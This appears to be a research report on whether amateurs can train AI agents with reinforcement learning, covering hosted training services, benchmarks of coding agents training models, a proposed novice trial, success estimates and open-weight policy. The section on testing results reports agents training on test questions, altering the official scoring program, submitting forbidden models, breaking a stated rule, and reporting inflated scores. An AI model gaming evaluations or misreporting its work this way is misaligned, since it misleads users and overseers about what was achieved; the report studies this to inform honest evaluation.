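The hosted version of ART, described on the Weights & Biases product page *SERVERLESS RL*, divides the work in a similar way. CoreWeave (2025), the cloud company behind the service, called it the first publicly available, fully managed service of its kind, although OpenAI had opened a managed service to some customers earlier that year. On the ART project page, the seller claims 40% lower costs and 28% faster training.

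OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning hides even more from the customer, who supplies tasks and a grader that scores each response. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* now carries a notice that the company is winding the platform down. The timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations* has three stages:

- since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model cannot start;
- since July 2, neither can those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days;
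- from January 6, 2027, nobody can start a new training job.

Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's service will probably end sooner. A customer on OpenAI's forum notes, in *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, that o4-mini is the only model the service trains this way, and OpenAI plans to shut down both o4-mini and its fine-tuned version on October 23, 2026. Amateurs who have never used the service can no longer start there. OpenAI's timetable covers only its own platform, and in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) was still extending its own o4-mini training to more regions.

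OpenAI's withdrawal may mean that few developers wanted to train models. Tessl quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, who argues that a small elite now trains more than ever while everyone else improves prompts, tools and harnesses. Arize sells to the second group, so Voss has an interest in this view. The growth Prime Intellect reports is also evidence against it.

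### A mathematics agent for under $5

In July 2026, NVIDIA published a tutorial on using Lab to train its model Nemotron 3 Nano to solve math problems with Python. Readers install Prime Intellect's command-line program, download a ready-made environment, measure the model's starting score and launch the run from a settings file. NVIDIA estimates that setup takes about five minutes.

The run takes 100 updates, each with eight rollouts for each of four problems, for a total of 3,200 rollouts. On 32 test problems, the model went from 7 correct answers (21.9%) to 29 (90.6%). NVIDIA spent less than $5 in total. Readers can download the finished adapter.

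The gain is more than seven times its standard error, so luck with the questions can't explain it. However, 32 problems are too few to measure the trained model's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. A reader who changed a setting and got 27 right instead of 29 couldn't tell whether the setting had made the difference.

The low starting score may also partly reflect the test setup. NVIDIA allowed five turns instead of the environment's usual 100 and switched off the model's reasoning. In the failed attempt that NVIDIA prints, the model was asked which x makes 2⁸ equal to 4ˣ. It used all five turns calling tools that the environment did not support, and never answered. It almost certainly knew the mathematics, so much of the gain may have come from learning which tool to call and when to stop. That is a real improvement in an agent, but a clearer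 prompt, more turns or the model's normal reasoning might have achieved a good part of it without training. Readers can easily check this by testing the untrained model under those conditions.

The tutorial is good evidence that a beginner can complete a reproduction, since it gives exact commands, fixed software versions and a price that most hobbyists can afford. It is weaker evidence that beginners can train agents for their own tasks, because Prime Intellect had already supplied the problems, the Python tool and the verifier. The price carries over to some extent. If the shop owner's rollouts were about as long as NVIDIA's, her 25,600 rollouts would cost about $40, and the time she spent would be worth far more than that.

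### What remains of the five skills

The table combines the companies' descriptions with what the projects described so far had to do themselves.

| Skill | What a service takes over | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a task and a base model | Hosting many models, ready for a baseline test | Deciding whether the task suits training and how broad to make it |
| Writing the environment and verifier | Templates, shared environments, sometimes a judging model | The tasks, tools and reward for anything new |
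| Running rollouts | GPUs, scheduling, recovery from crashes, fresh weights | Turn and length limits, and tools that can handle the load |
| Diagnosing failures | Logs, charts and stored rollouts | Reading them and deciding what to change |
| Testing the result | Commands that run an evaluation | A fair baseline and enough unseen tasks |

Running rollouts is the only skill that a hosted service comes close to making unnecessary. Even OpenAI's service, the most packaged of the four, left customers to choose the task, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* required the task to be clear and have verifiable answers. Raja still got useless text diagrams from runs on Prime Intellect's hosted service.

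Hosting also changes who deals with the hidden systems faults described earlier. The provider's engineers see thousands of runs, so they will probably notice a mismatch between engine and trainer sooner than an amateur would. But if they miss it, the customer can't inspect their servers. Lab is a partial exception, because anyone can read the code of prime-rl. Customers still have to deal with other faults themselves. In 2025, for example, Zhang described Tinker's converter between messages and tokens as limited in coverage and stability. An outage at Amazon's cloud also made his login fail, and he lost two days because he assumed that Tinker was not ready for serious use.

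Evidence about who uses these services supports the same conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Tinker's first users were researchers who already had experience with this kind of training and wanted to avoid managing GPUs. Their choice is good evidence that the service saves work, since experts can judge the alternative, but it doesn't show how beginners fare. The company says that business customers have since trained models that beat leading commercial ones at the customers' own tasks, including search agents and hardware design, but it chose which successes to report.

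Tinker keeps adding models and documentation. It started with 14 models and now offers models with four billion to a trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* gives beginners tested recipes to start from, including for search agents that use tools, and has instructions for both people and coding agents.

### The provider as a point of control

Customers of a hosted service can train only as long as the provider allows it, unlike people who use their own GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, allows but does not require the company to review what customers do and upload, through software or staff. The company may also suspend or end access without notice. The terms exclude people and countries under sanctions and ban unlawful, fraudulent and harmful uses in general language, but do not list kinds of agent that customers may not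 train. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, sets further rules for the company's own models.

Some of the terms affect harmless customers. One clause forbids uploading legally protected data, including financial information, so the shop owner would have to strip payment details from her past requests. Another forbids benchmarking the service, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's claims.

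Hosted services vary in how they check customers' identities. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning, it admitted only "verified organizations", according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Tinker began with a waitlist, which a journalist interpreted as a possible safeguard against abuse in BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product*. Zhang, however, attributed his early access partly to a personal contact at the company. The waitlist ended in December 2025. Tinker's terms now require accurate account details and forbid customers to hide their identity, but the clause on accounts does not describe any document check.

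How much a provider could learn from monitoring depends on the service. With Tinker, the reward function can stay on the customer's computer. The company receives text and an advantage for each token, and a reviewer would have to infer from these what the customer is trying to teach the model. Lab also runs the environment, so its staff could in principle read the tasks and the scoring code. These possibilities follow from how the services work. Terms that allow monitoring don't show that anyone does it, or that a reviewer would recognise a dangerous agent in training.

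The provider's control weakens further once a customer has the weights, because anyone with a downloaded adapter and the open base model can run the agent anywhere. Tinker lets customers download adapters for open models and tries to keep them available for 30 days after an account closes, unless the company closed it for a breach of the terms. The terms allow Tinker to refuse downloads for its own models. OpenAI keeps its fine-tuned models on its own platform, and they stop working when it retires the base model. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted.

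Someone refused by one provider can try another. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes software for a training server that accepts Tinker's calls, Baseten sells a service with the same main functions and downloadable checkpoints, and AgentScope, a project for building agents, documents similar calls. Switching may take little more than changing the server address and access key. Providers could agree on common checks, but a customer with enough skill could still rent GPUs and run an open framework. A refusal would mostly stop people who can't do that, who are also the people who gain most from hosting. The clearest documented refusal so far is OpenAI's decision to turn away new customers, whatever they wanted to train.

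## Can AI coding assistants supply the missing expertise?

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can write programs, run commands and search the web for hours with little supervision. An assistant may be able to train a model alone, and nearly all the evidence concerns assistants working this way. There is much less evidence on whether an assistant can help a novice succeed who would otherwise have failed.

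How well an assistant does alone can differ from how well it does with a novice. It may do badly alone because it sticks to the wrong method, but do well with a novice who has read that another method exists. It may also do well on a task that researchers have specified exactly, but fail the shop owner because she forgot to say that sale items are not refundable. Measuring how much an assistant helps novices requires their success rates with and without it, and its score when working alone provides neither rate.

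### Ten hours alone with one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a base model, a test on which to improve its score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training code, data or settings. It used four base models of up to four billion weights and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agents could use any training method, but they could not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checked each run for cheating, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

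The overall score gives each test a weight proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are versions that the developers themselves trained to follow instructions, so the tests on which that training helped least count most toward the total score. Based on the published scores, competition mathematics and graduate-level science each make up about 23% of the total, and function calling makes up about 7%.

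| Models tested | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Base models without examples | 7.5% |

Worked examples in the prompt achieved two thirds of the best agent's gain without any training. The main exception was function calling, where the examples hardly helped but Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average from 1.5% to 75.9%. That increase accounts for about a third of Claude's overall gain, even though function calling has a small weight in the overall score.

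An amateur with one narrow task may care more about the best single results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google had the harder job of training a model for general use. The 89% also calls for caution because the public copy of the test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent trained on them in runs with three of the four base models. The rules cancel such runs, so the 89% should come from a clean one, but the language model that checks for cheating can make mistakes.

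Scores have risen since March. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written instructions for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9%. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions with newer models and a later version of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, GLM-5.2 scored 29.5%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%, the highest of the models they ran.

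The researchers had downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that earlier agents had found, which may explain part of the improvement over 23.2%. But 36.4% is above the around 30% that Rank and colleagues say an agent can reach just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

### How little of it was reinforcement learning

These scores measure how well agents can train models, but they are little evidence of how well agents can use reinforcement learning, because the agents hardly used it. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench. Among runs where the first method could be identified, Claude Code chose supervised fine-tuning of all the weights in 72%, and Codex chose fine-tuning with an adapter or a similar small set of weights in 90%. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues,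 2026) ruled out reinforcement learning by design. Its agents could choose the training data and a few settings, and a fixed program did the fine-tuning.

| Study | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues | Main method of every agent | GRPO in 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, always as a second stage |
| Yu and colleagues | The default in their instructions | Allowed when test results supported it, but missing from their list of observed methods |
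| Lim and colleagues, own experiments | Main method in most runs they describe | GRPO in some mathematics runs, and when a person asked for it |
| Wang and colleagues | All training, with LoRA adapters | None |

The gap is even larger for agentic reinforcement learning. None of the seven PostTrainBench tests requires the trained model to work through a long series of tool calls, and the function-calling test uses only simple ones. When Claude models used GRPO, they rewarded a single correct answer. They did not have to write a harness, reset a database after every rollout or exclude tool replies from the update.

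Supervised fine-tuning may be a sensible choice with only ten hours, since it needs no rollouts and rarely collapses. But a novice who asks an assistant for "the best way to train my model" will probably get fine-tuning, even for a task where reinforcement learning would do better. Another benchmark, Agent² RL-Bench, tests whether agents can design, debug and run reinforcement learning within a fixed workspace and budget, according to Gao and colleagues. That makes it closer to this report's subject, but like the previous benchmark, it measures what agents can do, not how much they help novices.

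### Installation and debugging

AI coding assistants are best at fixing faults that produce an error message. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. Its first attempt, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours with only 38% of the training finished. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The scoring program then could not load the model because a file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for Claude, plus up to $30 for the GPU. A novice could easily have given up when the first attempt ran out of time or when the model failed to load.

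Assistants can also find some faults that produce no error message. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, GLM-5.2 trained two versions of a model. One solved one of 30 competition problems, and the other solved two. GLM-5.2 then found that a settings file was cutting off answers at 2,048 tokens. After the limit was corrected, each version solved seven.

These are selected successes, however. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents carry out training reliably, yet only 900 of the 1,338 runs verifiably started any training. The rest include runs by weaker models, some of which quit early. Even capable agents repeat the same few mistakes. Gao and colleagues list several, such as leaving the end-of-text marker set incorrectly, so the trained model never stops writing, or trying one recipe after another without reading the failed answers.

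Written instructions prevent many of these mistakes. The instructions in AutoTrainess tell the agent to look at 15 randomly chosen answers after each test and decide whether the data, the training or the prompt format caused the failures. Without the testing instructions, the share of failed test commands rose from 7.6% to 22.8%, and the score with one base model fell from 32.6% to 24.0%. Without the training instructions, the score fell to 20.2%. Both scores are lower than the 26.7% the agent reached with no instructions at all, so either partial instructions can do harm, or the scores vary too much between runs to show how much each part contributes.

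Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a similar package, with a record of its experiments, notes taken from the documentation of training libraries, and a second agent to diagnose each version of the model it was training. On three tests, Claude closed 75% of the gap between the base model and the official one with the package, compared with 49% without it. This supports the optimists' view that experts can write down much of what they know, and a novice can download such notes as easily as an agent can.

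The studies don't show whether assistants would notice faults specific to reinforcement learning, such as a tokenizer mismatch or a reward component that never varies. A wrong end-of-text marker is easier to notice because it shows up in the first answer someone reads.

### Knowing when to change the plan

Assistants were much worse at abandoning a method that had stopped working. Lim and colleagues compared each training experiment with the next in the same run. The assistant changed the algorithm, the source of data or the sequence of stages in only 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). In the rest, it adjusted details such as the learning rate.

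More advice did not help. In three of the runs with the full package, the main agent adopted all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about details but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On a programming test, the diagnosing agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 rounds. The main agent wrote the GRPO scripts but never ran them, and fine-tuned the model 14 times instead.

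The researchers then restarted three finished runs from partway through, each in two ways. In one, they told the agent to switch to a specific method, which included GRPO each time. In the other, they only asked it to reconsider its approach. All versions had the same amount of time left.

| Test | Agent's original continuation | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
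| HumanEval, short programs | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The agent stuck with supervised fine-tuning every time it was asked to reconsider, but when told to switch, it wrote and ran the reinforcement learning code itself. The AIME results could be due to chance, but the other two gains are large.

This is partly encouraging for novices, because the agent needed only one sentence of advice and no help with mathematics or programming. A tutorial could teach the rule behind that advice, which is to try reinforcement learning when fine-tuning has stopped helping and a program can check the answers. But the researchers chose when to give the advice and which method to suggest after seeing how the runs had ended. A novice would have to decide during the run, and some changes of method make the model worse.

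Giving the instruction at the start was less useful. When a reviewer told the agent at the outset to spend most of its AIME budget on reinforcement learning, the scores peaked early and then fell. The agent kept adjusting the same few settings and never went back to its best version, so someone still had to notice that the new plan had also stopped working.

### Testing the result honestly

An assistant that tries to please its user may report a gain that isn't real. Rank and colleagues recorded 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material or submitted a forbidden model. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and copied them ten times, with a comment in its code about repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA". Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, also had the most cases, with 12 in 84 runs. In one, it renamed the functions in the test problems but kept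 everything else. Kimi K2.5 couldn't get its own training to work and submitted the official model instead.

Some violations may have occurred because the assistant lost track of a rule. After two and a half hours, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid interface to write training examples. Four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used the interface for that anyway. The researchers think the rule had dropped out of the text the model could still read. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no recorded violations, so the choice of assistant matters.

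Newer assistants haven't solved the problem. In six trial runs with Claude Fable 5, Lim and colleagues recorded one programming score of 54%, well above Claude Opus 4.6's average of 32%, but they also found contaminated data and changes to the official scoring program. In one mathematics run, the agent's own evaluation gave 13.3%, probably the only score a novice would have seen, while the official evaluation gave 0.

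The shop owner can protect herself by keeping her test requests on a computer the assistant can't reach and scoring the final model there. Wang and colleagues used this kind of separation when their agents trained three base models over five rounds to improve in mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. After each round, the agents saw the results of one set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden until the end.

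On the hidden tests, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, gained only 2.3 percentage points on average. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6, and an open system called CheetahClaw lost 0.3. About four fifths of Claude Code's total gain came from two of its 15 results, in medicine and programming on the same base model. The larger gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine, came partly from the model learning to end its answers with the letter of the chosen option.

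These agents had a harder task than most amateurs because they had to improve one model in five fields at once, but they made an error that any amateur could make. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the version with the best visible scores came before the last round, so someone who kept the final model would usually have kept a worse one. An assistant can avoid this by saving every version and choosing among them with a separate set of tests, if the user knows to ask.

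### Writing the environment and its reward

NVIDIA published the best demonstration of environment building in July 2026, a workflow for Codex with GPT-5.5 on one rented 48 GB GPU. The user writes no code. In 40 minutes to an hour, Codex installed NVIDIA's training software and completed a small reinforcement learning run as a check. The user then asked for an environment in which a model counts coloured stars in a picture, and gave Codex an existing environment as an example. Codex built the new environment and used it to train a vision model with two billion weights, whose accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

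The article is about reinforcement learning research, but the instruction for this training run was to use supervised fine-tuning. The model therefore never had thousands of chances to find a weakness in the scoring code. The reward was also unusually easy to get right, because a program that draws seven red stars can supply the correct answer itself. The shop owner's assistant can't determine which refunds are correct unless she explains her policy. NVIDIA also wrote three sets of instructions for Codex in advance, and says that researchers must still set the goals and review the results.

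Salesforce promotes SFR-VibeTrain as an assistant for people who lack training skills, but this too is a company's account of its own product. A third demonstration comes from a user, Dan Austin, who built ai-trains-ai, a system in which one model learns to train others. Claude Fable 5 reportedly wrote all the system's code. If so, an experienced engineer can now direct such a project without writing the code. But if the claim also covers the early version with the broken tool score, the assistant wrote both the faulty code and the tests that failed to catch the fault.

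Raja, the newcomer who trained a model to draw text diagrams, had similar trouble. His assistant reported no faults in the reward, and he found the problem only by looking at the diagrams. In Rajan's audit, a model also approved repairs that failed when the tests ran.

An assistant is still useful if the user gives it a narrower job. It can write 50 examples of wrong refunds and run the verifier on each, and because the verifier is code, its results don't depend on the assistant's judgement. But the assistant may not think of the wrong refund that matters most to this shop, and it can't know that a customer would be unhappy with a technically correct reply.

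The evidence is most limited on whether an assistant can choose a task and a base model, because the researchers in all five studies made both choices before the agent started. An assistant can run several base models on 50 of the owner's requests and report how often each succeeds. None of the studies tested whether it would advise the owner against training when a better prompt would be enough.

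### A trial with novices

None of the studies and demonstrations above compares novices who have an assistant with novices who don't. Raja is one person without a comparison, and the people who guided the agents in the experiments by Lim and colleagues were not novices. A trial could settle the question with 80 working programmers who have never trained a model. The organisers would sort them by programming experience and then assign them at random to two groups. A third group would have no people in it:

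- 40 programmers with documentation, web search and a hosted training service, but no AI assistant;
- 40 programmers with the same resources and a current coding assistant;
- 40 runs in which the assistant receives the same written task and works alone.

The third group makes it possible to answer the two questions at the start of this section separately. If the assistant does as well alone as with a novice, the novice adds nothing. If novices with an assistant do better than either does alone, each supplies something the other lacks.

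Everyone would get $200 of computing and two weeks to train a refund agent for a simulated shop. The organisers would provide the shop's rules, a copy of its database, 300 past requests and a choice of five base models, two of which almost never succeed. Participants would write the environment and the verifier themselves and finish with reinforcement learning. As one realistic trap, the database would let an agent mark an order as refunded without paying the customer. Two or three specialists should try the task first to confirm that it is possible within the budget.

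The organisers would test each finished agent once on 500 new requests, stored where neither the participants nor their assistants could reach them. They would score the payments themselves rather than use the participant's reward function. An agent would succeed if it beat the best of the five base models, given a good prompt, by at least 10 percentage points. If the agent's results differed from that base model's on 30% of the requests, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.4 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a 10-point gain.

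Each participant would also report the gain they thought they had achieved. Comparing this with the organisers' figure would show whether assistants make novices better at judging their results or only more confident. The organisers would test reward design separately by running each verifier on a fixed set of wrong refunds.

The number of people needed depends on how much the assistant helps. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

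n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without the assistant and q is the rate with it. If the assistant raised success from 20% to 50%, 36 people per group would be enough, and 40 would allow for a few who drop out. A rise from 20% to 35% would take about 135 per group.

Computing for all 120 attempts would cost at most $24,000, probably less than paying the programmers. Keeping the first group from using assistants would be harder because many programmers now use them every day. Participants would have to work on computers that the organisers supply and monitor. The result would also soon be out of date, but the organisers could repeat the third group's attempts with each new assistant without recruiting anyone.

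## How many actors can realistically succeed?

Nobody has counted the amateurs who have trained a better agent, so any estimate has to combine what companies do count, such as downloads, published models and customers, with guesses about the rest. The estimate below illustrates how the answer depends on those guesses, and its figures should not be quoted as findings.

### What the usage figures count

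Download counts are the largest figures but the least useful. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to trl*, a page of download statistics, warns that its counts may include automated builds and mirror servers. The counts can also understate use, since a hobbyist who installs TRL once and trains all year adds only one download.

Different measures of popularity also give different rankings. In Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison, verl had more stars than TRL but about a thirtieth of the downloads. Tinker had 363,000 downloads a month, although its first users were researchers who already knew this kind of training.

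Counts of published models come closer to measuring finished work. Hugging Face reported more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. Many of these were trained without reinforcement learning, and one person can upload several versions of the same model. But the figure leaves out everyone who kept their model private or used another library.

Uploaders can tag a model with its training method, but the tags are a poor guide to how many people have used that method. In April 2025, a search of Hugging Face for the tag "GRPO" found 91 models. Of the 30 on the first page, 22 were compressed versions, leaving 8 others. One small model, Bellatrix, appeared eleven times under four accounts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, excludes such repackaged copies and any model with five or fewer downloads. The search also missed everyone who hadn't added the tag.

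Contributed environments show that people are working on agents in particular. According to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), outsiders contributed more than 400 environments and tests in two months, and over 500 people applied for its reinforcement learning residency. But the count of environments leaves out private ones like the shop owner's. The company also paid bounties, one person can contribute several environments, and building an environment doesn't require training a model in it. Course enrolments have a similar weakness, since people can sign up and never start a run.

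Prime Intellect reports only "hundreds" of users for hosted training. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, cites more than 6,000 customers, but that figure covers all of the company's services.

### An illustrative estimate

The 130,000 public models are the most usable starting point:

people who try = models × share using reinforcement learning ÷ models per person × allowance for private work

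The number of models per person is a rough estimate based on a different kind of model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found at least 1,055 accounts that had published 3,471 models with the safety training removed, or about 3.3 each. The other two values are guesses. If 5% of the models used reinforcement learning and five people tried it for every one who published, about 10,000 people or small teams have tried. The estimate falls to about 2,000 with 2% and two people, and rises to about 40,000 with 10% and ten people. These figures include some academics and companies but leave out people who used neither TRL nor a library built on it.

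The next table gives a middle guess for each later step, with a range in brackets.

| Step | Reproduction | Own-task agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt it | 80% (70–90%) | 20% (10–30%) | 1% (0.5–3%) |
| Finish a run | 60% (40–80%) | 50% (30–70%) | 25% (10–50%) |
| Gain survives a held-out test | 70% (50–90%) | 30% (10–60%) | 15% (5–30%) |
| Can repeat it on a new task | 40% (20–70%) | 40% (20–70%) | 40% (20–70%) |

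Some of these estimates have a little evidence behind them. Two of the six projects by lone developers and pairs described earlier ended with a convincing gain on unseen tasks, which is close to the 30% estimate for own-task agents. The true share may be lower because people publish successes more readily than failures. For repetition, 10a Labs found that 61% of its accounts had published only one model, so 39% had published more than one. This is weak support, because someone who stopped after one model may have been able to make another.

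Multiplying the steps gives the following numbers of successful people or teams:

| | All low guesses | All middle guesses | All high guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, once | 280 | 3,400 | 26,000 |
| Reproduction, repeated on a new task | 60 | 1,300 | 18,000 |
| Own-task agent, once | 6 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Own-task agent, repeated on a new task | 1 | 120 | 3,500 |
| General agent, once | 0 | 4 | 180 |
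| General agent, repeated on a new task | 0 | 1 or 2 | 130 |

The range for own-task agents is so wide that both optimists and specialists could claim it. To see which guesses matter most, change one at a time and leave the others at their middle values:

| Guess changed | Own-task agents at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| People who try reinforcement learning | 60 | 1,200 |
| Share who attempt an own-task agent | 150 | 450 |
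| Share who finish a run | 180 | 420 |
| Share whose gain survives a held-out test | 100 | 600 |

The four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, an overall range of roughly 35 to 1,500 would be about as trustworthy as the ranges for the individual guesses.

The estimate depends most on how many people try, which has little to do with expertise. A popular tutorial could double that number in a month. The next most important factor is the share of them whose agents still show a gain on a held-out test, and the dispute about expertise is over this share. The estimate is also a poor guide to how many novices succeed, since many of the people who publish models are experienced programmers.

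### Skill, money, time and the starting model

In the middle estimate, 300 of the 2,000 people who attempt an own-task agent succeed, or 15%. Some of the other 85% may have the skill but fail for other reasons. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 25 run out of money or free time and another 20 have a task that no model they can afford can solve. Then 15 of the remaining 55 succeed, or 27%.

In practice these causes are hard to separate, because skill saves money. The run that trained the debugging agent cost $34. If the shop owner needs 10 to 50 such runs, the average range for users of Prime Intellect's hosted service, she will spend $340 to $1,700. An expert who spots a broken verifier after two runs will have spent $68. If the owner gives up at $500, she will probably say that she ran out of money, though with more skill she might have finished. A bad choice of base model is also hard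 to classify, because it shows a lack of skill only if a better model was available.

For general agents, money is a more plausible limit. Dan Austin couldn't afford a full run of his system for training command-line agents. Since then, the TMax team has published a complete recipe, and reproducing it is enough to get a general agent. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, repeating one of the team's runs would cost about $7,000 to $11,000, including the sandboxes.

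A sponsor could therefore raise the estimate substantially just by paying for compute. If one in ten of the 1,300 people who can repeat a reproduction on a new task could also manage the eight servers that TMax used, paying for their compute would produce about 130 general agents instead of 4. The one-in-ten figure is another guess, and running eight servers takes some systems skill that using a single GPU doesn't.

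Better starting models raise the success rate but leave less for training to improve. TMax's recipe, for example, barely improved the strongest model the team tried. As released models get better, more amateurs will have a good agent, and fewer will need to train it themselves.

### One publisher may be enough

A third position is that the number of trainers hardly matters. Once a competent group publishes an agent's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and running a model takes far less skill than training one.

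*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of all downloads. Models with their safety training removed show how one producer's work can spread. One account published 192 of these models, under 6% of the originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, or 22% of all the copies that 10a Labs found. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Removing safety training takes a different technique from training agents, but an agent's weights could spread in the same way.

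Simple probability shows when the number of trainers stops mattering. Suppose each of N capable groups has an independent chance p of publishing an agent that suits some particular purpose. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1%, the estimate's three values for own-task agents give:

| Capable groups | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 300 | 95% |
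| 5,000 | almost 100% |

It matters a great deal whether 6 groups or 300 can succeed, but going from 300 to 5,000 makes almost no difference. The groups don't have to be amateurs. Research teams built TMax and OpenThoughts-Agent and published the models, so the question is already settled for agents of that kind.

One reply is that published agents go out of date. Without extra training, a later and slightly larger Qwen model nearly matched Austin's calculator agent. An agent can also become outdated when the software around it changes, as FrogNano's lower score in a different harness suggests.

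A published agent may also not suit anyone else's purpose. A refund agent trained for one shop has learned that shop's rules and database, so the owner of another shop still has to train her own or find a general agent that can follow her policy from a prompt. This reply is strong for narrow tasks, where p is close to zero for any given purpose, but weaker for general agents, because their developers train them to handle unfamiliar work.

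The last reply is that hosts can trace or remove a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that removal from sites such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But it says nobody can recall weights after their release, because motivated people can find copies elsewhere. In 10a Labs' data, one account had made 936 copies, 11% of the total. That account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, though 10a Labs doesn't report who removed them.

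Tracing a model's origin depends largely on what its uploader declares. *The ATOM Report* follows a model's ancestry through a tag that names its parent, which an uploader can leave out to hide the parent. Tracing is harder when a model has been modified repeatedly, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from the original. A host can usually find the account that uploaded a model, but the account may not identify a person.

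These replies limit the third position but don't refute it. They give the shop owner a reason to care whether she can train an agent herself. They are much less reassuring to someone worried about a general agent that many people can use, because one good release may be useful for months before it goes out of date or a host removes it.

### Rules that would release tools but not agents

The same argument is relevant to proposals to restrict agents. *Keep The Future Human*, a policy proposal, holds that nobody should build systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their builders can guarantee the systems are secure. It recommends "Tool AI" instead, and its chapter *Engineering the future* argues that people can have the benefits of AI without the risks if AI remains a human tool.

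The proposal covers what companies build, whether or not they release it. A narrower rule for open weights would let developers publish models that answer questions or write code, but not models trained to pursue long tasks on their own. This rule would work best if only the large laboratories could turn the published models into agents.

The main objection, from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, is that technical restrictions on fine-tuning are infeasible for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can train them. The 2026 edition adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. If the third position is right, even a few such actors are enough to justify that concern.

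A rule could also forbid people to publish converted models, and hosts could remove the ones they find. Enforcing it before publication would be hard. Keep The Future Human proposes tracking computing power, but training the debugging agent took two GPUs about 13.5 hours, which would be very difficult to distinguish from ordinary use. Training a large general agent would be easier to notice. Surge AI's run on a trillion-weight model, for example, used 64 GPUs.

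The 2026 report also discusses marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk from what is already available. By this measure, a rule adopted now would do little about agents at today's level, because their weights are already public. It could matter for future models more capable than any released agent. If developers released such a model only as a tool, the added risk would depend on whether someone could convert it into an agent and how much of the model's ability that agent would keep.

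### Starting from a model that is not yet an agent

The amateur successes are weak evidence on that question, because most of them began with models that could already use tools or follow instructions. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion weights and found that open models matched GPT-5 on tasks needing a single tool. Someone who starts with one of the better models is therefore improving an existing agent.

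The most direct evidence comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian technology company Yandex on an 80-billion-weight model it trained from scratch. Yandex gave the same supervised fine-tuning, called a cold start, to a Qwen base model and to an early version of its own model that had learned to reason but had not been trained on tool-use data. The Yandex version did much worse on most agent benchmarks. After Yandex added tool-use data to the original training, the gap shrank considerably, and its model matched or beat Qwen's on some tasks.

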